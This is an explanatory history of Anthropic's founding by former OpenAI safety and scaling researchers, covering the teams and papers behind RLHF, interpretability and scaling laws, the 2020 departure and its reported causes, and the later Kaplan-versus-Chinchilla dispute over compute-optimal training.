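# The 2021 founding of Anthropic as a move of safety researchers and their methods

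## What OpenAI's safety and scaling researchers had built by the end of 2020

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company known for its Claude models. Seven colleagues from OpenAI, the laboratory that later released ChatGPT, founded it at the start of 2021. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had been OpenAI's vice-president of research. His sister Daniela Amodei, its president, had managed several of OpenAI's technical teams. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), the two describe a group who knew one another from OpenAI, the research lab Google Brain and academic physics, and who wanted an organisation devoted to a single bet on "scaling plus safety".

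People in that position bring mostly know-how to a new company. Some of it is in published papers, which any competitor can read. The rest is tacit knowledge, which people use but have not written down, and which they pass on mainly by working together. Anthropic's founding is a good case for distinguishing the two, because OpenAI kept using some of the same methods after the group left.

### The methods in plain words

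A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. The network is a long calculation with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them so that the network better predicts what comes next in a huge collection of writing. The model generates text by making these predictions repeatedly. A large model can also translate, summarise or answer questions, but training it only to predict text doesn't particularly steer it towards helpful responses. It might follow a question with an answer, a second question or a joke, because ordinary text might do the same.

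Developers correct for this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. They show someone two answers to the same request, record which one the person prefers, and repeat this thousands of times. They use those choices to train a preference model (OpenAI's papers call it a reward model), which scores answers by how much people would prefer them. The language model then writes more answers, the preference model scores them, and further training makes the language model more likely to write answers that score well. In Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), Dario Amodei pointed to a weakness of RLHF, which is that the only explanation for why the model gave one answer and not another is the average of what the raters liked.

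A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error, or how badly it guesses the next piece of text, from its size, its data and the computation used to train it. Researchers train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results, and use it to predict how well a much larger model should do before training it. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Amodei gave a rough illustration in which each doubling in size lowers the error by 0.1 units. Individual skills improve less evenly. He said that a model with five billion parameters always fails to add two three-digit numbers, while one with a hundred billion gets the sum right 70 or 80 percent of the time. An ability can therefore change abruptly even while the error falls smoothly, which is one reason a group worried about safety took an interest in scaling.

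Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model behave harmfully in order to find and reduce its faults. A tester might try to get it to insult someone or explain how to make a weapon. Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a trained network and try to work out which parts respond to what, and how those parts combine to produce the output.

### Teams and papers, 2016 to 2020

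Amodei joined OpenAI in mid-2016, a few months after it opened, and brought a safety agenda with him from Google. While there he had written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with Chris Olah, Paul Christiano and others. The paper describes five ways a machine learning system can do harm its designers never intended, and ties them to the kinds of system people were building at the time. In *Building Anthropic*, a recorded conversation among the co-founders that Anthropic published years later, one of them remembers talking to twenty researchers at Google Brain to win support for publishing the paper. The same founder thinks the list of problems has not held up very well, and that the paper mattered because it got credible people at several institutions to agree that AI safety was a real subject. Some of the people behind Anthropic had therefore already taken a research programme from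 one employer to another before they left OpenAI.

Wiblin (2017) reported in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* that OpenAI's safety team had two people, Amodei and Christiano, in an organisation of about 55, with a third due within weeks. That summer the two published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* with Tom Brown and with Jan Leike and others at DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory. People compared pairs of short clips of a simulated figure moving, and the figure learned to do a backflip from their choices. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for language models descends from this work. That November, TWIML AI (2017) still described Amodei as team lead for safety research in *AI Robustness and Safety with Dario Amodei*. When Amodei left three years later, he and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, were setting its research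 direction together, according to OpenAI's (2020) notice of his departure.

By May 2020 the one team had become several. Danny Hernandez, a research scientist on one of them, listed the teams in an interview with Koehler, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*.

His own team, Foresight, did the scaling work. Most of its members were former physicists, and Hernandez thought this showed: the rest of the field chased record scores, while they wanted to understand why systems improved. Foresight's output included

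- *AI and Compute*, by Amodei, Hernandez and others, which found that the computation behind the largest training runs had grown about 300,000-fold since 2012;
- *How AI Training Scales* (2018), by Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan and Amodei, which gave a way to measure how many computers can usefully share one training run;
- *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan and colleagues;
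- *AI and Efficiency* (2020), by Hernandez and Brown, on how far better algorithms had cut the computation that a given task needs.

Christiano led the human-feedback team, called Reflection. It worked on getting systems to use human feedback well and on the longer-term problem of keeping powerful systems in line with what people want. After the backflips, the team turned to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) and *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020). When Daniel Filan introduced Christiano on the podcast AXRP (2021), he said Christiano had ended up running OpenAI's "language model alignment team". In this field, "alignment" means making a system pursue the goals its designers intend.

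The Clarity team, led by Olah, worked on interpretability. Olah had come from Google Brain, where he worked on DeepDream, a program that turns a network's inner patterns into pictures. In 2020 the team released *Microscope*, a public collection of images for every layer of several well-known networks, so that researchers could look up what an individual neuron responds to. The team chose the name because biology changed once people could look at cells, and they hoped for something similar with neural networks. That year Olah and colleagues also published *Zoom In*, an essay on tracing how neurons connect into small working circuits. Another safety team studied safe exploration, such as how a cleaning robot could learn its way around a house without breaking a vase.

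Jack Clark, a former technology journalist, ran policy. 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, an interview with him and his colleagues Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, gives his title as policy director. Brundage was first author of *Improving Verifiability in AI Development* (2020), about how an AI laboratory could make claims that outsiders can check. Clark's team worked closely with the safety teams, whose researchers answered its technical questions. Clark wanted governments to measure AI progress for themselves, Hernandez told Koehler and colleagues, and Foresight tried to supply examples. Staff also did some informal probing for misuse. One founder recalls, in the Anthropic conversation, sitting in an English airport getting GPT-2 to write fake news articles, and messaging Amodei that this could matter a great deal for policy.

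Most of these people met while working on the language models GPT-2 (2019) and its much larger successor, GPT-3 (2020). According to his biography at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *Dario Amodei*, Amodei led the efforts to build both models, as well as several teams working on long-term safety, including interpretability and human preferences. Several of the other safety researchers were also building the company's main models.

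Much of the skill passed from person to person. Hernandez advised anyone who wanted to join to find an expert willing to spare an hour, ask what to study for the next three months, and then come back. Tom Brown had taken such advice from Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, before he was hired, and Hernandez's own first contact at the company became his manager. One of the founders says in the Anthropic conversation, about a later method, that once the training target is clear "you just have to fiddle with enough of the details", and papers seldom record all of those adjustments.

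### Whether the scaling was safety work

The founders have since described scaling and safety as one programme. One of them says in that conversation that RLHF "was the whole reason for scaling these models up", because the models of the time "weren't smart enough" for it. Human feedback works by selecting among the answers a model already gives, so it has little to select from if nearly all of them are incoherent. Another founder adds that the scaling research took place inside the safety team because forecasts of AI progress would help get safety taken seriously. Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that the group believed, more strongly than most of OpenAI, that more computation would keep improving models, and also that computation alone would never give a model its values.

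All of this is hindsight from people with a stake in the story. Anthropic builds some of the world's most powerful models and justifies doing so on grounds of safety. A history in which building bigger models was safety work from the start helps the company make that case, so evidence from before the split deserves more weight.

Some evidence from before the departure supports the founders' claim that they trained larger models for the sake of safety. In 2019 Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao, who quotes him in her later book on OpenAI, that the team wanted "a language model that humans can give feedback on and interact with", one strong enough to hold a real conversation about human values. By Hao's account, the first GPT model was too limited for that, and Amodei's researchers joined forces with its creator, Alec Radford, to train larger ones. The founders therefore did not make up this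 motive after leaving, although the 2019 statement is still Amodei describing his own project. The evidence on forecasting is firmer, because Hernandez was describing Foresight as a safety team seven months before the departure. He acknowledged that its work also served capabilities, saying that better prediction "both puts you into a safer space and a more capable space".

Human feedback was probably a real reason for the move to larger language models around GPT-2, but it is not believable as "the whole reason" for everything up to GPT-3. The programme was not there from the start. In 2017 the test bed for safety that Amodei described to Wiblin was Universe, a platform on which software agents played browser games. He wanted to train an agent on one racing game, move it to another and study how it went wrong. Hao also reports several motives for the size of GPT-3. Amodei wanted to lengthen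 OpenAI's lead over less careful rivals, and argued for building the model fast while holding back its release. Sutskever wanted to test his own hypothesis about scale, Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, wanted the most ambitious attempt possible. Some researchers would have preferred to increase the size in smaller steps.

### When a method counts as in use

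A method is production practice when a company routinely uses it to train, test or release a model that customers use. Publishing a method, or demonstrating it once on a research model, does not meet that standard. A published method may go unused for years.

By the end of 2020, OpenAI had barely any experience running a commercial product. Its first, a service that let other companies' software send text to GPT-3 and get text back, was about half a year old. Daniela Amodei had earlier run trust and safety teams, which handle fraud and abuse, at the payments company Stripe. In the Anthropic conversation, the founders remember her asking, after they had finished GPT-3, whether they had heard of something called trust and safety. Scaling had come closest to everyday commercial use, since it had produced the model that customers were paying for, while most of the other work was still research.

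How far each method travelled after that comes down to three questions:

1. Did the people who made the method move to Anthropic? Author lists are a start, but they do not show who could actually make the thing run.
2. When did a company first use it in a product? The time between the paper and that date is a rough measure of how long the know-how took to become routine.
3. Did OpenAI reach the same point without them? If it did, and about as fast, then either the papers were enough or enough of the know-how had stayed behind.

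## The departure of December 2020: who left, who stayed and what they could take

OpenAI announced the departure on 29 December 2020 in an end-of-year notice that showed no sign of a quarrel. OpenAI wrote that Dario Amodei and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a project that would probably do less product development and more research. Altman thanked Amodei and looked forward to a collaborative relationship "for years to come". The notice also included Amodei's remarks to staff from earlier that month. He had told them that he was proud of their work together and that they all shared the goal of safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work.

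Most of the rest came out in 2026, as both companies prepared to go public. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin told the story in The Wall Street Journal in March, and the Greek newspaper To Vima republished their article. Kevin Roose wrote about it in The Atlantic at the end of September, drawing on internal emails, chat logs and more than 150 interviews for his book The AGI Chronicles. Two Chinese press articles summarize his at length in translation, 龙's *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事* for the financial news site Wallstreetcn and *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026) from the technology outlet 量子位. The two summaries differ on some details.

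These reporters' sources were recalling a quarrel with colleagues who had since become their main competitors. The emails and memos from the time are better evidence than the remembered conversations.

### Three years of disputes

The first serious dispute was about money. In 2017 Elon Musk, OpenAI's main backer, was pulling away, and the laboratory needed other funds. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever came up with what colleagues called the Countries Plan. According to 龙, OpenAI would auction the rights to its future AGI among governments, on the reasoning that some state would eventually seize the technology anyway. Hagey and Jin add that Brockman had in mind the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, which include Russia and China. In December 2017 Amodei wrote to both men and other executives that the plan would worsen an arms race, could lead to human-rights atrocities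 and would undermine OpenAI's moral legitimacy. He considered quitting. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Atlantic that the company had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country.

Musk left early in 2018 and Altman stepped in. Amodei agreed to stay as long as Brockman and Sutskever would not be in charge, and Altman promised him that. Amodei then learned that Altman had told Brockman and Sutskever they could fire Altman if he did the job badly, which Amodei thought conflicted with the promise to him. Soon afterwards Brockman asked to join the language-model project, which Daniela Amodei was leading with Alec Radford. She refused and offered to step down rather than have him on it. Her brother told a staff meeting that Radford did not want to work with Brockman either, which mortified Radford. Brockman stayed off the project.

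In 2019 Microsoft was negotiating to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI had promised in its charter to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. Amodei wanted the contract to guarantee that Microsoft could not block a merger with such a project. He did not get the guarantee, and he came to believe that Altman had conceded it, or had never raised it, and had then misled him. Altman does not remember the dispute, according to 量子位.

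That November Altman made Amodei vice-president of research. In an email, he told the board that Amodei had agreed in return not to "denigrate projects he doesn't believe in that others want to bet on". The truce lasted a few months, until Altman called the Amodeis into a conference room and accused them of getting colleagues to send the board complaints about him. (Holden Karnofsky, Daniela's husband, sat on the board.) Altman named another executive as his source, but when Daniela brought her in, the executive had no idea what he was talking about. Altman then denied having said it, and the Amodeis started shouting. He later told The New Yorker that this was not quite how he remembered it, and that he had only accused them of "political behavior".

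The release of GPT-3 in 2020 led to more disputes, this time about customers. Amodei asked Altman who was approved to use the model during private testing, and Altman gave him a list. Amodei later said he had found a longer list that Altman had not mentioned. Altman also wanted to offer early access to the rapper Kanye West, whose state of mind was causing public concern at the time, but Jack Clark stopped it.

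The customer list and the Microsoft clause were about who could use a powerful model and who could stop it. Other grievances were about rank. In 2018 Amodei was angry to learn that Altman and Brockman were meeting Barack Obama without him, and he resented Brockman discussing the company's charter on a podcast when Amodei had contributed more to it. Hagey and Jin treat power and credit as causes of the split alongside safety, and the details they give support this.

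### The reported demand for a veto

By 2019 Amodei was writing to colleagues that OpenAI's progress on safety might be temporary and that commercial pressure could override it. He considered moving to DeepMind, but Jared Kaplan, the physics professor who worked on the scaling laws, suggested taking the safety-minded people and starting a company instead. During 2020 the group set up private Slack channels, including one named BATNA, short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", a negotiator's fallback if talks fail. In the months before they resigned, they used Slack to work out which researchers to take, where to find money and how many GPUs they would need.

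Amodei meanwhile gave Altman his conditions for staying. In Roose's account, the main one was that the safety team, which Amodei would lead, should be able to veto the release of new products. OpenAI refused. Hagey and Jin do not mention a veto. They report that Altman came to Amodei's house to ask him to stay, and that Amodei said he would stay only if he reported directly to the board, and that he could not work with Brockman.

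The two versions are compatible. Either arrangement would have weakened the chief executive's control over what the company did with its models, and Amodei could have asked for both. The veto therefore probably did come up, although it rests on Roose's reporting alone. It is weaker evidence of why the group left. According to 龙, Amodei expected Altman to say no and hoped the demand would push him into a compromise, and by then the group had a fallback and a channel named after it. Granting the veto might have kept them, but nobody involved seems to have thought it likely. (Anthropic later wrote release rules of its own.)

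In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a long memo that divided AI companies into market companies, such as OpenAI, which expect to improve the world by building and selling products, and public-good companies, which do safety research and deal with the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal mixture was 75 percent public good and 25 percent market. The memo is one of the few documents from the departure, and it describes a company that would sell products from the beginning, though as the smaller part of its work.

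### What the separation terms allowed

Once it was clear that Altman would not meet the conditions, the group hired lawyers. Daniela Amodei led the negotiations, which the leavers called "the Divorce". As 龙 reports the terms from Roose's article:

- the leavers had a few weeks in which to recruit whichever OpenAI employees they wanted;
- after that they would not poach anyone for a year;
- they could take some internal research documents with them;
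- neither side would disparage the other in public.

量子位 confirms the recruiting window and the year that followed it, but describes the documents and the disparagement clause as points under negotiation and does not report the outcome. Some independent support for the disparagement clause comes from 2024, when OpenAI released former employees from their non-disparagement agreements except where the clause was "mutual". At least one outside observer guessed then that the exception referred to the original Anthropic group. If so, the warm tone of the December 2020 notice is weak evidence of how the two sides got on, since each had a contractual reason to be polite.

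For the transfer of methods, the clause about documents matters most. Internal documents can hold the settings and failed experiments that papers leave out, so permission to take even some of them would have saved the new company from repeating work. But neither summary specifies which documents the group took, or how many, and neither includes permission to take code, trained models or the human comparisons that OpenAI collected for its preference models. The founders began work without computers, GPUs or data, and they would have had to rewrite the software for large training runs, mostly from memory, and pay people for new comparisons.

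At a video meeting of the whole staff in December, Altman reported on research progress and gave the floor to Amodei, who said that he and six others were resigning to start an organisation devoted to safe AI. Staff filled the chat with exclamation marks and wondered who would train GPT-4 and who their new manager was. Clark typed "I love you all". Then the seven screens went black because OpenAI had removed all seven people from the meeting, cut off their email and Slack, and locked their laptops remotely.

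### The first months

A few hours later the seven held their first video call as a separate group. They had wanted to call the company Sparrow Systems, after a fable in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in which sparrows look for an owl to help them before working out how to tame one. Somebody already owned the web address, so they settled on Anthropic and founded the company in January 2021.

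Colleagues kept joining during those weeks. According to their public profiles, Nicholas Joseph, an engineer, left OpenAI in January and Amanda Askell, of the policy team, left in February, which roughly fits a recruiting window of a few weeks. The founders planned a laboratory of about 50 people, and Amodei estimated that building AGI would cost about $10 billion.

The public heard about the company at the end of May. Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021) reported that Anthropic had raised $124 million, six and a half times the average for a first large funding round, and about an eightieth of what Amodei thought AGI would cost. Tech Brew also noted that OpenAI described its work as "research and deployment" and Anthropic as "safety and research".

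### Why they left

The founders say they left because of concerns about safety and a belief in scaling. Their belief in scaling explains what they did next better than why they left, because they could have scaled models at OpenAI. The company had just trained GPT-3, and its leaders had their own reasons to want larger models.

Safety was certainly part of why they left, and people outside the founding group agree. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, defended his employer in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022), a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. In a comment on the post, a former employee wrote that plenty of safety-minded staff had objected to decisions that sped up AI development, and connected these objections with many of the departures, "though not directly my own".

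The disagreement was partly about how to make a model safe. In the December 2020 notice, Mira Murati, whom OpenAI had just put in charge of research, product and partnerships, said the company would carefully put its models into products and so gain "experience with safe deployment". Amodei's group feared that a company with customers would give up safety whenever it cost too much. OpenAI's position is reasonable, since a company does learn about misuse from real users, and Anthropic has since released commercial models of its own. But a company that plans to learn safety by releasing products depends heavily on the judgment of whoever decides when to release them, and by 2020 Amodei did not trust that person.

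Amodei's distrust of Altman is the best documented of the three motives. According to Tech Brew's summary of an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, he wrote in his private notes, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." In Roose's account, Amodei saw Altman as a two-faced manipulator and Brockman as power-hungry and reckless.

People who had been on the other side of the quarrel later came to similar views. Sutskever, one of the two men Amodei had wanted to keep from running the company, wrote memos on Altman, which The New Yorker also described. They include a list of alleged patterns of behaviour that starts with "Lying". Murati gained from Amodei's departure, but Fortune (2025) reports that she told staff in 2023 that she did not feel "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI". Their views make it harder to attribute the distrust to a personal feud, but they do not prove that Altman deceived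 Amodei over the Microsoft clause or the customer list. On those two matters there is only Amodei's account, and Altman says he does not remember.

Some of those who stayed saw the Amodeis differently. One former colleague told Roose that Dario Amodei would declare something the moral thing to do, and that "because safety" became his shortcut for winning any argument. This infuriated people on other teams, because disagreeing with him made them seem not to care about safety. Managers suspected he was using the word to gain control of decisions, and OpenAI employees still privately describe him and his sister as hungry for power and keen to look virtuous. In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both declined to comment when Daily Sabah asked about the rivalry between their chief executives.

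Distrust of Altman was probably Amodei's deciding motive. He had objected to OpenAI's plans since 2017, but a promise or a promotion had persuaded him to stay each time. By late 2020 he no longer believed the promises. His distrust mattered to him for safety reasons, because he expected the technology to be dangerous in the hands of someone he could not rely on.

### Seven founders or eight, and how many followed

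Most sources count seven founders. When Anthropic filed to go public in June 2026, Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* referred to "seven former OpenAI employees". Inter Capital, an investment firm, names them as Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. "Employees" is slightly loose, since Kaplan was a Johns Hopkins professor who consulted for OpenAI. When the shares began trading on 19 November 2026, 钛媒体's *硅谷最昂贵的一场分手* still counted seven co-founders and put each one's holding at more than $20 billion.

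The eighth name is Benjamin Mann, the second author of the GPT-3 paper, who left OpenAI at about the same time. Lenny's Newsletter's *Anthropic co-founder on quitting OpenAI, AGI predictions, $100M talent wars, 20% unemployment* calls him a co-founder, as do many other sources. By Roose's account, seven people resigned together at the staff meeting, and seven is the better figure for the founding itself. The company had Mann's knowledge from the start, whether or not he is counted as a founder.

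Estimates of the whole group vary more. OpenAI's "handful" was the lowest. Hagey and Jin write that the Amodeis left with "nearly a dozen other employees". Howie Lempel, commenting under Hilton's post, listed departures using public information, but warned that he had no inside view of OpenAI and that LinkedIn profiles often give a poor sense of what someone contributed. Thirteen names had become public by then: the seven founders and Mann, followed by Askell, Joseph, Tom Henighan, Danny Hernandez and Kamal Ndousse. That makes eleven people besides the Amodeis, which agrees with Hagey and Jin. The count leaves out people who had quit OpenAI earlier and joined Anthropic from elsewhere.

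### Whether "the entire safety team" left

The popular claim that OpenAI's entire safety team left is wrong. It appears in the show notes for the interview with Mann, which describe "leaving OpenAI with the entire safety team".

Hilton's list of misconceptions includes the belief that most of OpenAI's alignment researchers left for Anthropic. He wrote that, apart from interpretability, the main group working on alignment at the time of the split was Reflection, the human-feedback team. Of its seven members, four were still at OpenAI in August 2022 and none was at Anthropic.

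Hilton had an interest in the matter because he worked for OpenAI, and Altman and Murati had both read a draft of his post. In March 2026 he added a warning that many of the post's claims were no longer true and that OpenAI's leaders tended to make misleading statements. But anyone can check this count. *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* has nine authors. Without Amodei, who ran research, and Radford, who worked on language models generally, seven remain, and none of them went to Anthropic in 2020 or 2021. The poaching ban does not explain this, because it had expired by the time Hilton counted.

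Several commenters accepted the number but thought it gave the wrong impression. One agreed that Amodei was the only person from the one team officially working on safety who had gone directly to Anthropic. But the commenter argued that many people in other jobs, often in engineering, had joined OpenAI because they cared about safety, and that a large share of them had left, some to follow Amodei and others to go elsewhere. Lempel thought that giving more weight to senior people might also change the picture. Hilton then added a line saying his figure was not a complete account of the split.

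The share of OpenAI's safety researchers who left depends on which teams count as safety teams. Hernandez had called Foresight, the scaling group, a safety team in May 2020, and nearly all of its best-known researchers left: Kaplan, McCandlish, Henighan and Hernandez himself. The interpretability team lost its leader, Olah. Several of its members stayed at OpenAI, but most of those stopped working on interpretability, and Hilton concedes that most of OpenAI's research on the subject ended with the split. The policy team lost Clark and Askell but kept Miles Brundage. Paul Christiano, who led the human-feedback team, left in January 2021 but did not go to Anthropic.

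Within about two months, OpenAI lost nearly everyone who had been running its safety work, and most of them went to the same place. It kept most of the people who had been training models on human preferences day to day. Of the leaders who left, Daniela Amodei had been vice-president for safety and policy, and her brother had led the safety team before his promotion. Their loss mattered most to outsiders wondering who would now argue for caution at OpenAI, but the transfer of a method depends at least as much on where the people who can put it into practice go.

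### Which authors moved

The author lists of five papers show how unevenly the know-how moved. In the table, authors count as having moved if they went from OpenAI to Anthropic between December 2020 and the end of 2021. *Zoom In* stands for the whole series of Circuits papers.

| Paper | Moved to Anthropic, 2020–21 | Did not move then | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) | Kaplan, McCandlish, Henighan, Brown, D. Amodei | Chess, Child, Gray, Radford, Wu | 5 of 10 |
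| The GPT-3 paper (2020) | Brown, Mann, Kaplan, Askell, Henighan, Clark, McCandlish, D. Amodei | Ryder, Subbiah, Dhariwal, Neelakantan, Shyam, Sastry, Agarwal, Herbert-Voss, Krueger, Child, Ramesh, Ziegler, Wu, Winter, Hesse, Chen, Sigler, Litwin, Gray, Chess, Berner, Radford, Sutskever | 8 of 31 |
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) | Brown, D. Amodei | Ziegler, Stiennon, Wu, Radford, Christiano, Irving | 2 of 8 |
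| *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020) | D. Amodei | Stiennon, Ouyang, Wu, Ziegler, Lowe, Voss, Radford, Christiano | 1 of 9 |
| *Zoom In* (2020) | Olah | Cammarata, Schubert, Goh, Petrov, Carter | 1 of 6 |

Amodei's name is on four of the five papers, but as head of research he would have been on many papers whose code he never ran. Without him, the scaling paper has four movers out of nine, including its two lead authors, Kaplan and McCandlish. The GPT-3 paper has seven out of thirty, including Brown, who led the engineering, and *Learning to Summarize* has none.

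Anthropic therefore started with people who had fitted the scaling laws and trained the largest language model of the day. For human feedback it had mainly Brown, who had worked on the method for simulated figures and text, and Amodei, who had helped invent it. Its staff could also read the papers, and perhaps some of the internal documents. In interpretability it had Olah, who had set the direction of the research, but none of the other five people who had done the work in *Zoom In*. One of them, Shan Carter, followed Olah to Anthropic later. Chelsea Voss, who worked on several of the later Circuits papers and on *Learning to Summarize*, stayed at OpenAI.

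Among the human-feedback authors who did not join Anthropic, Geoffrey Irving had gone to DeepMind before the split. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center and Daniel Ziegler joined Redwood Research, both non-profits working on AI safety. Nisan Stiennon had also left OpenAI by the time of Hilton's count. The other four, Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu, Ryan Lowe and Voss, stayed. Jan Leike, who had worked with Christiano and Amodei on the backflip experiment, came from DeepMind in January 2021 to lead them, and within about a year the enlarged team had human feedback working in OpenAI's commercial models.

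## Scaling laws: predicting a model's performance before training it

Anthropic was better staffed for scaling than for any other method, because both researchers who led the main paper had moved there. But the paper was public, and any rival with enough computers could apply its formulas without hiring anyone.

### The 2020 method

A very large training run usually costs too much to repeat, so developers have to decide beforehand how big the model will be and how much text to train it on. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) showed how to make that decision from much cheaper experiments.

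The researchers trained many small models, from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The training sets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They measured each model's loss on text it had not seen. The loss is the average of the natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, with the minus sign dropped. Better predictions give a lower loss, but it cannot reach zero because no model can predict text perfectly.

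On a graph with logarithmic axes, the losses lay close to a straight line, which is the sign of a power law. For models that had plenty of text and trained until they nearly stopped improving, the formula was

L(N) = (Nc / N)^0.076

- L is the loss per token.
- N is the number of parameters, leaving out the embeddings, which are the tables that turn each token and its position into numbers the network can use.
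- Nc is a constant, about 8.8 × 10^13 parameters. It is the size at which the formula gives a loss of exactly 1, and it depends on how the text is cut into tokens.
- The exponent, 0.076, sets how quickly the loss falls as the model grows.

The network's proportions had little effect on the loss. Kaplan and colleagues found that, with the parameter count N fixed, changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent. This made the method practical, because a developer could plan a large model by its size alone and leave most of the design for later.

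The second result was a rule for dividing a fixed amount of computation between model size and training text. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND, where C is the total computation, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. With C fixed, a larger model must be trained on less text. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best N grows as C^0.73, which leaves D to grow as C^0.27. (Strictly, the C in this rule is the least computation that would reach a given loss, after a correction for the number of examples processed at once.) Most of any extra computation should therefore go into a larger model, and they wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." They also found that training should stop while the loss is still about 10 percent above where it would eventually settle.

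OpenAI applied this almost at once. The GPT-3 paper, from May 2020, cites the scaling analysis as the reason for training much larger models on fewer tokens than was usual. GPT-3 used about a hundred times the computation of the earlier experiments, and its loss was close to the extrapolated curve. OpenAI began selling access to the model in June, about five months after the scaling laws paper and before any of the researchers left to found Anthropic.

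### What the formula predicts

For a model with 100 million parameters, Nc/N is 880,000, and the predicted loss is 880,000^0.076, or about 2.83. For a model with a billion parameters, it is about 2.38, which is 16 percent lower. Every tenfold increase in parameters lowers the predicted loss by the same 16 percent, because 10^−0.076 is about 0.84.

Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, is the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing between. It is about 17 for the smaller model and about 11 for the larger one.

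Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by 5 percent, and halving the loss would take a model about 9,000 times larger, so progress gets expensive. The regularity of the trend made the spending defensible, because a company could estimate at least how much the loss would fall for the money it spent.

### Chinchilla

Two years later a team at DeepMind found that the spending rule was wrong. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best allocation in three ways:

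1. They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time, and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of computation. The best N grew as C^0.50.
2. They fixed nine budgets and varied the size within each. Plotted against size, the loss for each budget made a valley, and the bottom of the valley marked the best model. The exponent was 0.49.
3. They fitted one formula to all the final losses, L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. E is the loss that remains even for a perfect model, the second term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the third is the penalty for reading too little text. A, B, α and β are fitted constants. This gave 0.46.

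The three estimates in "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" all imply that model size and training data should grow roughly in step. To test this, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with as much compute as its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and was trained on more than four times as much text. It beat Gopher on a large range of tasks, as well as GPT-3, which had two and a half times as many parameters as Chinchilla. Its smaller size also meant that it needed less compute to run than either model.

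The gap between the two rules widens as budgets grow:

| Increase in computation | Larger model, Kaplan's rule | More data, Kaplan's rule | Larger model and more data, Chinchilla's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.2 times each |
| 100 times | 29 times | 3.5 times | 10 times each |
| 1,000 times | 155 times | 6.5 times | 32 times each |

Hoffmann and colleagues round the first row of Kaplan's rule slightly differently, to 5.5 and 1.8. The usual shorthand for the Chinchilla result is 20 training tokens per parameter. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on fewer than two. By the Chinchilla rule, it should have used GPT-3's computation to train a model of about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens.

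### Why the two rules disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how much the network adjusts at each step. Developers usually lower it towards zero during a run, and the loss improves as they do. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all their models and measured losses partway through, when the learning rate was still high. Those measurements made short training look worse than it would have been in a run designed to be short. Hoffmann and colleagues added that many of the 2020 models were tiny, and that the best-fit line bends slightly at larger sizes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still gives the partway measurements as the reason.

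Two studies from 2024 give a more mundane explanation. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) attributes most of the disagreement to leaving embeddings out of the parameter count N, combined with the small scale of the experiments. Embeddings are a small fraction of a large model's parameters, but in the smallest of the 2020 models they outnumbered the parameters that Kaplan and colleagues counted by more than a hundred to one. Simulating the Chinchilla experiments with the 2020 counting method gave an exponent close to Kaplan's.

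Tomer Porian and colleagues, in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), reproduced the 2020 result by training models, then removed its causes one at a time. The first was the uncounted computation in the network's last layer, which is nearly the same mistake. The second was the warm-up, during which the learning rate climbs to its full value. It lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, which is more than the smallest models should be trained on in total. The third was that small and large models need different training settings. After fixing all three, they got Chinchilla's answer, even though they did not match the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run. This is the best evidence of the three because it comes from new training runs and tested the DeepMind explanation directly.

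*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate DeepMind's correction, partly reconstructed the original data and found that the published margins of error for the third method were far too narrow. A new fit agreed with the first two methods, so the main result stands.

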